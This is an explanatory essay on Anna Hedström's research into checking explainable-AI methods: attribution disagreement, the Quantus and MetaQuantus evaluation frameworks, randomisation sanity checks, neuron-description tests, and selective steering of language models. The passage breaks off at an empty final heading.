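# Anna Hedström on the reliability of explanations and trust in AI

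## Background: Hedström's work and the problem of checking explanations

Anna Hedström is a machine-learning researcher in explainable AI, the field that develops ways of showing why a trained model gave a particular output. She trained at the Technical University of Berlin and is now at ETH Zürich. Her staff page at the Leibniz Institute of Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy in Potsdam (ATB, *Doktorand Anna Hedström*) lists her as a doctoral researcher. She wrote almost all the papers listed there with Marina Höhne, and several with Wojciech Samek. She led the work on Quantus, a software library for scoring explanations, and on MetaQuantus, a framework for testing those scores. More recently, she has turned to language models. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that intervenes in a running model to reduce its errors and abstains when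 it cannot make a confident correction.

Hedström's work on explanations starts from the practical difficulty of checking them. Anyone can produce an explanation for almost any model, and different methods often produce different explanations, but there is usually no known correct one to compare them with.

### How attribution methods score an image

Most of these explanations are attributions, which score each input feature by its importance to the output. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) uses a small network that identifies digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds. Suppose an image shows a 7 over a truck, and the network outputs "7". An attribution method scores each pixel's contribution to that output, and software draws the scores over the image as a heatmap. A viewer will conclude that the network used the digit if the bright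 pixels trace the 7, but will suspect that it used the background if they fall on the truck.

Four common methods get their scores in different ways:

- Gradient takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference image (often all black) to the real one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each average by the pixel's distance from its reference value.
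- GradCAM works at a late layer of the network, where coarse maps record which patterns appear where. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and stretches the result over the image.
- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, typically with a grey square, and records how far the class score falls.

Even when computed correctly, these methods can give different answers for a model with a single feature. Suppose the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs, and the input is 2. Gradient returns 0, because a small change to the input doesn't change the output. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 returns 1, the difference between the output at 2 and the output at 0. Occlusion with 0 as the filler also returns 1. If the reference and the filler are 1 instead, both scores are 0.

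Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind defines importance through choices the user rarely sees, such as what the input is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent. They say the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which formal properties one prefers. If they are right, some disagreements between methods come from different definitions of importance. Knowing this does little to help a doctor or loan officer looking at a heatmap unless the definition is provided with it.

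### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, named this conflict the "disagreement problem". They first asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as disagreement. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input and reports its coefficients, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features and reports their shares. Of the 25, 24 thought these two kinds of number could not be compared. Instead of the raw scores, the data scientists mostly compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy made refusal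 of a loan more likely and another in which it made refusal less likely, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the top *k* features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of those *k* features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both, and sign agreement counts it only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both. Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction. If one method lists income, age, debt and another lists income, debt, age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is one third. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the two explanations order any set of features the user picks.

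The team then ran six methods on models for tabular, text and image data. On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants described by seven features, feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures. This score overstates how well the methods agree, because the team compared the top five of the seven features, and any two sets of five must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore could not have fallen below 0.6, and random choice would have averaged about 0.71. Rank correlation can be negative, and for ten of the fifteen pairs of methods it was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions. On a classifier of news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

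On images, LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same predefined segments of each picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when they scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the coarseness of the features matters. The gap could also arise because LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related methods, and because a pixel-level correlation can be low even for two heatmaps that a person would call similar. The correlation of 0.001 is therefore good evidence that the pixel scores differ, but weaker evidence that a viewer would be misled.

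How people choose between conflicting methods is perhaps more worrying. In a separate study, 25 participants, about half from universities and half from industry, compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. If they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and Gradient×Input (the gradient multiplied by the feature's value) 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and about another third were that one explanation fit the participant's intuition better. Krishna and colleagues also report that only 14 people had met the problem at work, and 12 of them (86%) described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving the conflict. The other two proposed a metric such as fidelity, which is close to what Hedström recommends.

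Research since then has largely looked at causes. Some of the variation arises within a single method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied occlusion-style explanations to a network that finds floods in radar images, varying the size and shape of the covered region and what they filled it with. The heatmaps changed with these settings and sometimes contradicted each other. The filler is a problem because calm water looks dark to radar, so a dark patch may add a flood to the image instead of removing information. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, which suggests that how one divides and samples the image can matter more than how one turns the results into scores.

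Other disagreements come from the data or from the model. *GRANITE* (2026) traces some of them to features that interact or depend on each other, and offers a way to find the regions of the data where explanations agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines why models of different types can have different attributions even when their predictions match. This is a different kind of disagreement from the one Krishna and colleagues studied. Two models can reach the same answer from different features, so two conflicting explanations might both be correct, each for its own model.

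Researchers agree less about the remedy. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement while training the model, but as Schlegel and Hänsch note, explanations that agree closely can still be wrong together. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. This works well in the one-feature example above, where a reader can infer from a Gradient score of 0 and an Integrated Gradients score of 1 that the output has levelled off. But the reader must know exactly what each method computed and that neither result is noise, which is hard to know when comparing two heatmaps of a truck.

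### Why an explanation is harder to check than a prediction

The digit classifier's predictions are easy to check by counting errors, because whoever made the images knows which digit each one shows. Checking an explanation the same way would require a ground-truth explanation, a known correct account of what the network used. Hedström and colleagues point out that such accounts are generally unavailable for neural networks, because nobody can read the reasons for an output off the network's weights.

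A carefully built dataset does not solve this problem, because its designer knows which features are relevant to the task but not which ones the model uses. In the digit images, only the pasted digit determines the label. If a heatmap highlights the truck instead, either the explanation method has failed or it has correctly shown that the network reacts to backgrounds when it should not. A score that rewards heatmaps for highlighting the digit would give both cases the same low mark. Hedström and colleagues make this point about both toy datasets and expert annotations, and conclude that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true explanation labels.

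Even seeing the whole model may not be enough to check an explanation. *GRANITE* gives a toy model in which one feature appears as a linear term, twice its value. One standard way of simulating a missing feature, which ignores how features depend on each other, returns exactly that term. Another, which accounts for this dependence, adds a nonlinear component because the feature is correlated with a second one. One therefore has to decide what "importance" means before there is a right answer to compare with. This fits Sarpong and Commey's view, and it is a harder problem for Hedström's programme than missing labels alone.

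### What the metrics measure

Without a correct answer to compare with, researchers test whether an explanation has properties that a good one should have. Hedström and colleagues sort these into six groups:

- Faithfulness: changing the features with the highest scores changes the model's output the most.
- Robustness: a slight change to the input that leaves the output about the same also leaves the explanation about the same.
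- Localisation: the high scores fall inside a region marked in advance, such as the outline of an object.
- Complexity: a few features carry most of the score, so that the explanation is concise.
- Randomisation: the explanation changes substantially when someone replaces the model's learned weights with random ones.
- Axiomatic: the scores obey a formal rule, for instance completeness, which requires them to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the reference.

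These are not interchangeable. A heatmap that is the same for every image is perfectly robust but uninformative, which a randomisation test would detect. A heatmap with one bright pixel chosen at random does very well on complexity, because the usual formulas for complexity use only the scores, not the model. Faithfulness is closest to what most people want from an explanation, but testing it also involves altering the input, so it has the same problem with fillers that Schlegel and Hänsch found.

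Many researchers do not test explanations at all, or do so unevenly. In *Quantus x Climate*, a 2023 tutorial for climate scientists, Bommer, Hedström and colleagues observe that users tend to pick a method because it is popular or easy to obtain. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), Kibria, Lafond and Arslan reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, and found the evaluation largely unsystematic.

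A metric can also be wrong, and Hedström and colleagues draw on measurement theory to distinguish reliability from validity. A metric is reliable if it gives similar results under similar conditions, and valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy is reliable but not valid. One can discover the scale's error by putting a known weight on it, but a faithfulness metric can't be checked this way because there are no explanations whose true faithfulness is already established. Hedström and colleagues accept this, and hold that one can study a metric's reliability without ground truth but cannot determine its validity.

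Hedström and colleagues give trust as one of the purposes of explainable AI. Trust can mean warranted trust, which is reliance supported by evidence about the system, or felt confidence, which is how sure the user is. Even a false explanation can raise felt confidence. People who choose the explanation that fits their intuition will tend to end up more confident, since it shows the model using the features they think it should use. One participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and suspected bias in the underlying data. The same person might never have suspected bias after seeing only an explanation that gave most of the weight to prior offences, although the network and the defendant were the same. Whether suspicion or confidence was warranted depends on which explanation matched the network, and the participant could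 not tell that from the two charts on the screen.

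## The case for testing explanations before relying on them

Hedström's position is that researchers should test an explanation method before offering its output as a reason for trust. No single paper sets out the whole argument, but her papers and tutorials from 2022 to 2024 contain all the steps:

1. Explanations should strengthen trust in AI. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, give this as their reason for checking whether explanation methods are correct. They posted the first version of the paper in February 2022.
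2. Explanation methods conflict. In their 2023 climate tutorial, Bommer and colleagues (Hedström is the second author) applied five methods to one temperature map and compared the results around a cooling patch in the North Atlantic. The heatmaps can disagree there, and could lead scientists to different conclusions.
3. An explanation can look right and still be wrong. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, which Hedström co-wrote, warn about studies in which people judge descriptions of a neuron. The judges usually see only the images that activate the neuron most strongly, so they may approve a description that misses how it behaves the rest of the time.
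4. Researchers therefore have to measure the quality of explanations before anyone relies on them. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write that safety-critical uses need robust metrics to ensure that methods are good enough, "or at least, pass sanity checks".

The claim about plausible-looking explanations has the least support in her own experiments, since *CoSy* did not test human judges. The study by Krishna and colleagues is better evidence for it, because some participants chose whichever explanation fit their intuition.

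Even if every step holds, testing is necessary for trust but not sufficient. A faithful explanation may show that a loan model relies on race, which should reduce trust in the model. The argument also assumes that tests can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Hedström (2024) questioned this herself in a spring-school tutorial that March, warning that several metrics applied to the same problem often give conflicting results.

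Hedström and her co-authors address researchers and practitioners who have to choose a method. They write about trust, transparency and reproducibility, not about law. In the 2025 paper on steering language models, they add only that mature versions of the technique could help make AI products more trustworthy. The conclusion that regulators or auditors should refuse untested explanations comes from others.

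### Quantus

When Hedström and colleagues developed Quantus, no software library focused on evaluating explanations, so anyone who wanted to compare methods had to collect or write the code for each metric. By December 2023, when they presented it at the NeurIPS conference, Quantus had more than 30 metrics in the six groups described above. It worked with images, time series and tables, and they were adding support for text. Researchers had used it on models of liver disease, eye movements and satellite images. Kibria and colleagues adopted its six groups for their review of multimodal models.

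To use Quantus, a user supplies a trained model, some inputs with their labels, and either the explanations or a function that computes them. Localisation metrics also need a mask showing where the object is. The user picks a metric, chooses its settings and runs it. Quantus returns a score for each input, and the user can average these scores to compare explanation methods.

A test's settings can decide which explanation method scores higher. Suppose a model's output is *x* + 2*y*, and the input is *x* = 3, *y* = 1. Gradient scores the features 1 and 2, so it ranks *y* first. Gradient×Input scores them 3 and 2, so it ranks *x* first. A simple faithfulness test replaces each method's top feature with a filler value and records how far the output falls. If the filler is 0, replacing *x* lowers the output by 3 and replacing *y* lowers it by 2, so Gradient×Input scores higher. If the filler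 is the feature's average value, and the averages are 2 for *x* and 0 for *y*, the output falls by 1 and 2, so Gradient scores higher. Neither filler is a mistake. Hedström devoted the third part of her 2024 tutorial to how such choices change the ranking of methods.

### Choosing a method in climate science

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer, Hedström and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of testing to a real scientific question. Labe and Barnes had earlier trained a network to tell which decade a map of global temperatures came from. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. The heatmaps highlighted the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia as key regions. If another method had highlighted different regions, the scientific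 finding would have been different.

Bommer and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, using 40 simulated climate histories with a map for each year from 1920 to 2080. One network treated each map as a flat list of numbers, while the other, a convolutional network, kept the grid layout. The team scored several explanation methods on five properties, using two metrics per property, and compared every score with that of a random explanation.

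No method was best at everything. Integrated Gradients, LRP and Gradient×Input did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but poorly on randomisation. Gradient and three methods that average it over noisy copies of the input, the network or both were about as robust. They did better on randomisation but worse on faithfulness and complexity. Results for robustness, complexity and localisation varied between the two networks, so a ranking from one may not hold for the other.

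A scientist who wants to know which regions contributed to a prediction would probably give most weight to faithfulness, and so choose from the group that includes LRP. But that group did badly on the randomisation test, which many researchers treat as a minimum requirement. This should worry the scientist only if the test itself is reliable.

### The randomisation test and its repairs

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018. The tester computes a heatmap for a trained network, replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, computes the heatmap again and measures how similar the two are. The tester then randomises the next layer down, and continues until no learned weights are left. A heatmap that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned. For example, a method that only traces edges would outline the truck whatever the weights were.

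Adebayo and colleagues judged a method better if similarity fell faster. They preferred gradient-based methods to those that change the rules for passing signals back through the network, such as Guided Backpropagation, and suggested discarding methods that do poorly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to this use of the test. They found that it ranks methods differently from faithfulness measures, much as in the climate study. Hedström and colleagues later summarised three problems that they and others had identified.

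One problem with the randomisation test is the order in which it randomises layers. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still pick out the same patterns and pass them upwards, and the strongest of these may continue to dominate, so even a faithful heatmap may change little. Another problem is how heatmaps are scaled before they are compared. The original procedure scaled each heatmap by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature counted for or against the output.

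The most serious problem is the similarity measure, usually SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images and gives 1 if they are identical. Two images of unrelated noise have a similarity near zero, so a method that returned new random noise every time would appear to pass perfectly. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which could help explain why gradient-based methods did so well.

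Several of these critics have a stake in the outcome. Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek helped invent LRP, which belongs to the same family as Guided Backpropagation, and Weber and Lapuschkin worked on both the criticism and the repairs. But anyone can check the point about noise by comparing two random images.

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, and the extended paper of 2024 reports the experiments in detail. The first, Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for Model Parameter Randomisation Test), keeps the comparison of heatmaps but reduces the noise:

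1. Make 50 copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.
2. Compute a heatmap for every copy and average them.
3. Randomise the network from the bottom layer upwards, computing a new average at each stage.
4. Compare each new average with the original one.

They tried this with seven methods on two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Averaging made gradient-based heatmaps look considerably more similar after randomisation, which lowered their scores, but it barely affected Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The critics had predicted a narrower gap, but it narrowed by only about a tenth. Either noise explains little of the original result, or averaging over 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place. The second explanation seems less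 likely, because using up to 300 copies made little further difference.

The second repair, Efficient MPRT, avoids comparing heatmaps altogether. The tester computes one heatmap for the trained network and one for a fully randomised network, sorts the scores in each into bins, and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy:

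(entropy after randomisation − entropy before) / entropy before

If entropy goes from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. The idea is that a random network has learned nothing, so a faithful heatmap of it should be less informative. If a method returns noise, its entropy starts high, so it has little room to rise.

Hedström and colleagues applied the new test to ten methods and a random attribution, on the same two networks and on a smaller network trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 finding. No method was best on every task, and all did poorly in absolute terms. Random attribution scored lower than on the original test, which is an improvement, but it did not always come last. In some settings it narrowly beat SmoothGrad, GradCAM or a version of LRP. This could be a fault in those methods or in the new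 test, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The explanations from all ten methods changed to some extent when the weights were randomised, so all ten pass the test in its simplest form. The repaired tests generally scored higher for reliability than the original on MetaQuantus, though none came close to a perfect score. Hedström and colleagues also admit that noise may be a real property of a method, so removing it before the test could give a flattering or unrepresentative result. They conclude that no single metric can establish the quality of an explanation. A poor randomisation score is therefore not enough for the climate scientist to rule out LRP.

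### Descriptions of neurons

Heatmaps explain one output at a time. Other methods try to describe in words, such as "coffee mug", what a single neuron in the network detects. *CoSy* tests these descriptions by using a text-to-image model to generate pictures from them. The tester then runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network, and compares how strongly the two sets activate the neuron.

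Kopf and colleagues use two scores for the comparison. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control picture does, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. MAD is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the generated and control pictures, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control pictures.

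Unlike most tests of heatmaps, this test can be checked against some known correct answers. A neuron in the output layer has a known label, because the network's designers trained it to detect that class. Kopf and colleagues took 50 such neurons in each of four networks. The true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had between 0.44 and 0.49. This is strong evidence that the test can separate right from wrong descriptions of output neurons, but it may not work as well deeper in the network, where nobody knows the right description.

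They then tested three description methods on neurons just below the output layer in six networks. INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, CLIP-Dissect between 0.78 and 0.95, and MILAN between 0.44 and 0.65, which is often close to guessing. This may be partly because MILAN tends to give descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which an image generator cannot easily draw. The best method also depended on the score used. INVERT came first or tied for first on AUC in five of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect came first on MAD in five. INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising AUC, so its lead on AUC is not surprising. In a separate experiment on ResNet-18, all the methods' scores tended to fall in the lower layers.

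Other papers have since used the test, including *LINE* (2026), which proposes a new way of describing neurons. Like the test, *LINE* generates pictures from text, so the two may share blind spots. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) is stricter, requiring nine checks before anyone reads a model's neurons. Two of them compare the reading with what chance or arithmetic alone would produce, and researchers should not use a reading that fails either. They only have to report the other seven, but they must repeat all nine for every new model.

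### Steering a language model only when it helps

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* applies a similar rule to interventions. Steering means adding a vector to a language model's activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs, in order to change its behaviour. Most methods use a fixed strength, which can be too weak to correct an error or strong enough to spoil a right answer. Hedström and colleagues instead let the strength depend on how likely an error is. Their method, MERA, works as follows:

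1. Run the model on questions with known answers, recording its activations *h* and its error, which is 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. For each layer, train a linear probe to predict the error from the activations. The prediction is *w·h*, where *w* is a list of learned weights.
3. Choose a threshold α. If the predicted error is at or below α, do nothing. Otherwise add the smallest vector that brings the prediction down to α, which is *w*(α − *w·h*)/‖*w*‖².
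4. Try ten values of α on a separate set of questions. Keep only those that raise accuracy by more than a safety margin, and use the best of these. If there are none, do not steer at all.

The margin is √(ln(2*K*/δ)/(2*N*)), where *K* is the number of thresholds, *N* the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of a false improvement. With ten thresholds, 1,000 questions and a risk of 1%, accuracy must rise by about 6.2 percentage points. Hedström and colleagues derive this margin for scores between 0 and 1, but the change in accuracy on a single question can also be −1. For that wider range, the same inequality gives a margin twice as large, so the guarantee seems weaker than they state.

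They tested MERA on six small models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with five sets of questions. They read off each answer in two ways, either from the probabilities at the end of the prompt or from the first valid answer in the generated text. That makes 12 results for each set:

| Questions | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| SMS spam | 7 | 5 | 0 |
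| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| High-school exams | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Professional exams | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that steering achieved or, if accuracy fell, the share of accuracy lost. The best score was +0.87, on spam, and the only two losses were 0.01 each. So MERA rarely does harm, but it usually has little or no effect on the exam questions.

MERA's caution can also mean missing an improvement. On sentiment questions, one simpler method with a fixed strength scored +0.87 for a LLaMA model when the answer came from the end of the prompt, and −1.00, a complete loss of accuracy, when it came from the generated text. MERA scored 0 on both. A user who cared only about the first measure would have done better with the simpler method, but would have had to know in advance which measure mattered.

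Hedström's rule is easier to apply here than to heatmaps, because the questions have known answers and anyone can count the errors. But she and her co-authors tested only classification tasks, and they acknowledge that steering for one task could damage the model's other abilities.

Later studies suggest that this caution is justified. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that steering gave many models no improvement and made some worse. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites further failures, including concepts that researchers could not steer at any layer.

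Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 steering methods on two Gemma models, measuring both the intended effect and damage to fluency, knowledge, safety and other abilities. None of the methods that alter activations had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. The study did not include MERA, and the methods it tested were meant to make models express particular concepts, not to correct errors. But the result raises the question of whether a better prompt could match MERA, because the only prompt Hedström and colleagues compared it with just added "Think before you answer." to each question.

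Steering can also work for the wrong reason. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop a Qwen model from simply agreeing with users. They compared it with 960 random vectors of three kinds, adjusting the strength of each so that all disturbed unrelated text by about the same amount. The real vector had a larger average effect than all 640 vectors of the first two kinds. The other 320 were made from the same examples as the real vector, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. Four of these had a larger average effect than the real vector, so it failed the strict standard Luo and colleagues had set in advance. However, all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, so they are weak evidence that its effect had nothing to do with the intended concept.

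Selective steering has held up better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes an experiment that steered three models towards answering "unknown" on questions they were likely to get wrong. Steering only when a probe predicted trouble raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points for steering every time with the same downside. But the probe was no better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones than a much simpler measure, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer.

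## The case that the metrics need testing too

A user can use a metric to choose between conflicting explanations, but metrics conflict too. Hedström and colleagues showed this in 2023 with the network that identifies digits pasted onto photographs. They explained its predictions with Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, then scored the explanations with two common measures of faithfulness. Gradient ranked first under one measure and last under the other.

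Both measures involve replacing pixels with a filler and recording how the output changes:

- Faithfulness Correlation uses many random sets of pixels. For each set, the tester adds up the pixels' importance scores and records how far the output falls when the filler replaces them. The result is the correlation between the sums and the falls, so higher is better.
- Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order of importance, starting with the highest score. The result is the area under the curve that the output follows as it falls, so lower is better.

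These measures can rank explanations differently even when both work as intended. Suppose that replacing each of three pixels lowers the output by 10, 2 and 1 respectively, whether or not the other two are replaced. One explanation scores the pixels 3, 2 and 1, which is the right order but the wrong proportions. Another scores them 10, 1 and 2, which is nearly right in size but swaps the last two. Pixel-Flipping uses only the order, so it rates the first explanation higher. Faithfulness Correlation also depends on the sizes, so it rates the second higher, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.91.

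*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes such measures as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. It shows that no two of the three measures it examines always rank explanations in the same order. Metrics would therefore still conflict in some cases even if each were perfectly consistent.

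### The Challenge of Unverifiability

Hedström and colleagues argue that, without ground truth, it is impossible to find out which of the conflicting metrics is right about Gradient. They call this problem the "Challenge of Unverifiability". A model makes a prediction, a method explains it, and a metric scores the explanation. Any error in the explanation carries over into the score, so nobody can check the score without being able to check the explanation. The output neurons in *CoSy* are an exception because their labels are known.

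For heatmaps, that leaves reliability to test. A tester can keep the explanation method and the metric fixed, change the input or the model by a controlled amount, and check whether the scores respond sensibly. Hedström and colleagues compare this to the stress tests engineers run on software before release. They also say they are not interested in adding another metric to the existing ones.

### How MetaQuantus works

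MetaQuantus makes two sizes of change. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, while a disruptive one alters it. The tester can apply either to the input or to the model:

- In the Input Perturbation Test, the tester adds random noise to every pixel, for instance between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one.
- In the Model Perturbation Test, the tester multiplies every weight by a random number that averages 1. Its standard deviation might be 0.001 for a minor change and 2 for a disruptive one.

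After each change, the tester explains the prediction again and recomputes the quality scores. A good metric should give similar scores after a minor change, which Hedström and colleagues call noise resilience (NR), and different scores after a disruptive one, which they call adversary reactivity (AR). They measure each in two ways, which gives four numbers between 0 and 1:

- IAC-NR, stable scores: a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the scores for all test images before and after a minor change. It returns a p-value, which is low if the scores have shifted consistently in one direction. IAC-NR is the average p-value over several repetitions.
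- IAC-AR, changed scores: 1 minus the average p-value after a disruptive change.
- IEC-NR, stable ranking: the metric ranks the explanation methods on each image before and after a minor change. IEC-NR is the share of positions that stay the same.
- IEC-AR, worse scores: the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive change.

The meta-consistency score, MC, is their average:

MC = (IAC-NR + IAC-AR + IEC-NR + IEC-AR) / 4

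The table gives two results from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one from each of the two perturbation tests. Pointing-Game is a localisation metric that gives 1 if the most important pixel lies inside a mask around the object and 0 otherwise. The last two rows are metrics that Hedström and colleagues made bad on purpose to check the framework. One always returns the same scores, and the other returns random scores unrelated to the explanation.

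| Metric | Stable scores | Changed scores | Stable ranking | Worse scores | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Pointing-Game | 0.868 | 0.102 | 0.935 | 0.026 | 0.483 |
| Constant scores | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Random scores | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.31 |

Pixel-Flipping has an MC of (0.515 + 1.000 + 0.719 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774, and Pointing-Game has an MC of (0.868 + 0.102 + 0.935 + 0.026) / 4 = 0.483. Pointing-Game is steady under noise but hardly changes under disruption, much like the metric that returns constant scores. That metric has an MC of 0.5, slightly better than Pointing-Game's. An MC of 0.5 is therefore poor rather than middling, because a metric can reach it without using the explanation at all.

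The p-values also make the top of the scale hard to reach. If noise moves a metric's scores up about as often as down, the p-values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, although nothing is wrong. A metric with a little harmless randomness would then on average get an MC of at most about 0.875. On ImageNet, 15 of the 20 values for stable scores lie between 0.45 and 0.59. Even a very small shift gives a p-value near 0 if it goes the same way on almost every image. On plain handwritten digits, a metric called Complexity got 0.009 for stable scores in one test even though its ranking of the methods did not change.

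The share of worse scores rests on the assumption that disruption should lower an explanation's quality. This is debatable, since an explanation of a scrambled network could be just as faithful to that network as the original explanation was to the trained one. The assumption can greatly affect a metric's rating. In one ImageNet test, scores from Max-Sensitivity, a robustness metric, changed after every disruption, giving it 1.000 for changed scores, but only 2.3% of them got worse. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in practice and don't expect the share of worse scores to be close to 1.

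### What the tests found

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two each for faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity and randomisation. They used four sets of images: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, the digits pasted onto photographs, and ImageNet. They used the metrics to score six explanation methods on the three smaller sets and three methods on ImageNet.

No metric scored 1. Averaged over the two perturbation tests, the ImageNet results ranged from 0.480 for Faithfulness Correlation to 0.698 for Pixel-Flipping, both of which are faithfulness metrics. Across all four datasets, robustness and randomisation metrics did best as groups and complexity metrics did worst, but the differences were modest, with group averages from about 0.56 to 0.66.

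The most worrying result for users is that faithfulness metrics easily change how they rank explanation methods. On ImageNet, with three methods to rank, a random ranking would keep a third of the positions. Faithfulness Correlation kept 34% and 33% in the two tests, after changes too small to alter the prediction. On the smaller datasets, it kept between 18% and 20%, where chance would give 17%. Its rankings before and after a minor change were therefore almost unrelated. Pixel-Flipping did better, keeping 71% and 72% on ImageNet and around 30% on the smaller datasets.

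Some of this instability probably comes from the metrics themselves rather than from the noise in the image or the weights. Faithfulness Correlation picks its pixels at random, and in these experiments both metrics also used random values as the filler, so a second run on the unchanged image might also have given a different ranking. Choosing the top-ranked method after a single run is still unreliable, but averaging over many runs could partly fix the problem.

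Localisation metrics failed in a different way, by reacting too little to disrupted inputs. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large masks, since even scattered importance scores will often fall inside a mask that covers much of the image. The masks covered about 35% of the image for plain digits and clothing, and sometimes up to 64%, but only 25% for the digits on photographs. Pointing-Game's average rose from 0.586 on plain digits to 0.687 on the digits on photographs. The rise fits their explanation but doesn't show that mask size caused it, since the two datasets also had different backgrounds and networks.

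Hedström and colleagues advise using several kinds of metric together rather than choosing whichever has the highest MC. Faithfulness metrics may be unstable, but they test how an explanation relates to the model, whereas complexity metrics use only the explanation.

They also tried using MC to choose a metric's settings. They ran Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet with three fillers (black, random values and the average value) and four sizes of pixel set. The average value with sets of 102 features scored best, but all 12 combinations had similar scores. Earlier studies had found that such settings make a large difference to which explanation method ranks highest. These findings are compatible, because two settings can be equally reliable and still favour different methods. MC therefore gives a user little help in choosing between a black filler and an average one.

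This leaves room for manipulation. *Explaining4.0*, the final report from the University of Potsdam and ATB Potsdam on a research project that Höhne led, describes experiments in which subtle changes to a metric's settings made a chosen explanation method look better or worse. To address this, the project proposes the Mean Resilience Rank, which measures how stable a method's ranking is across many settings. It would reveal a method that comes first only with one unusual filler.

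### How far the results reach

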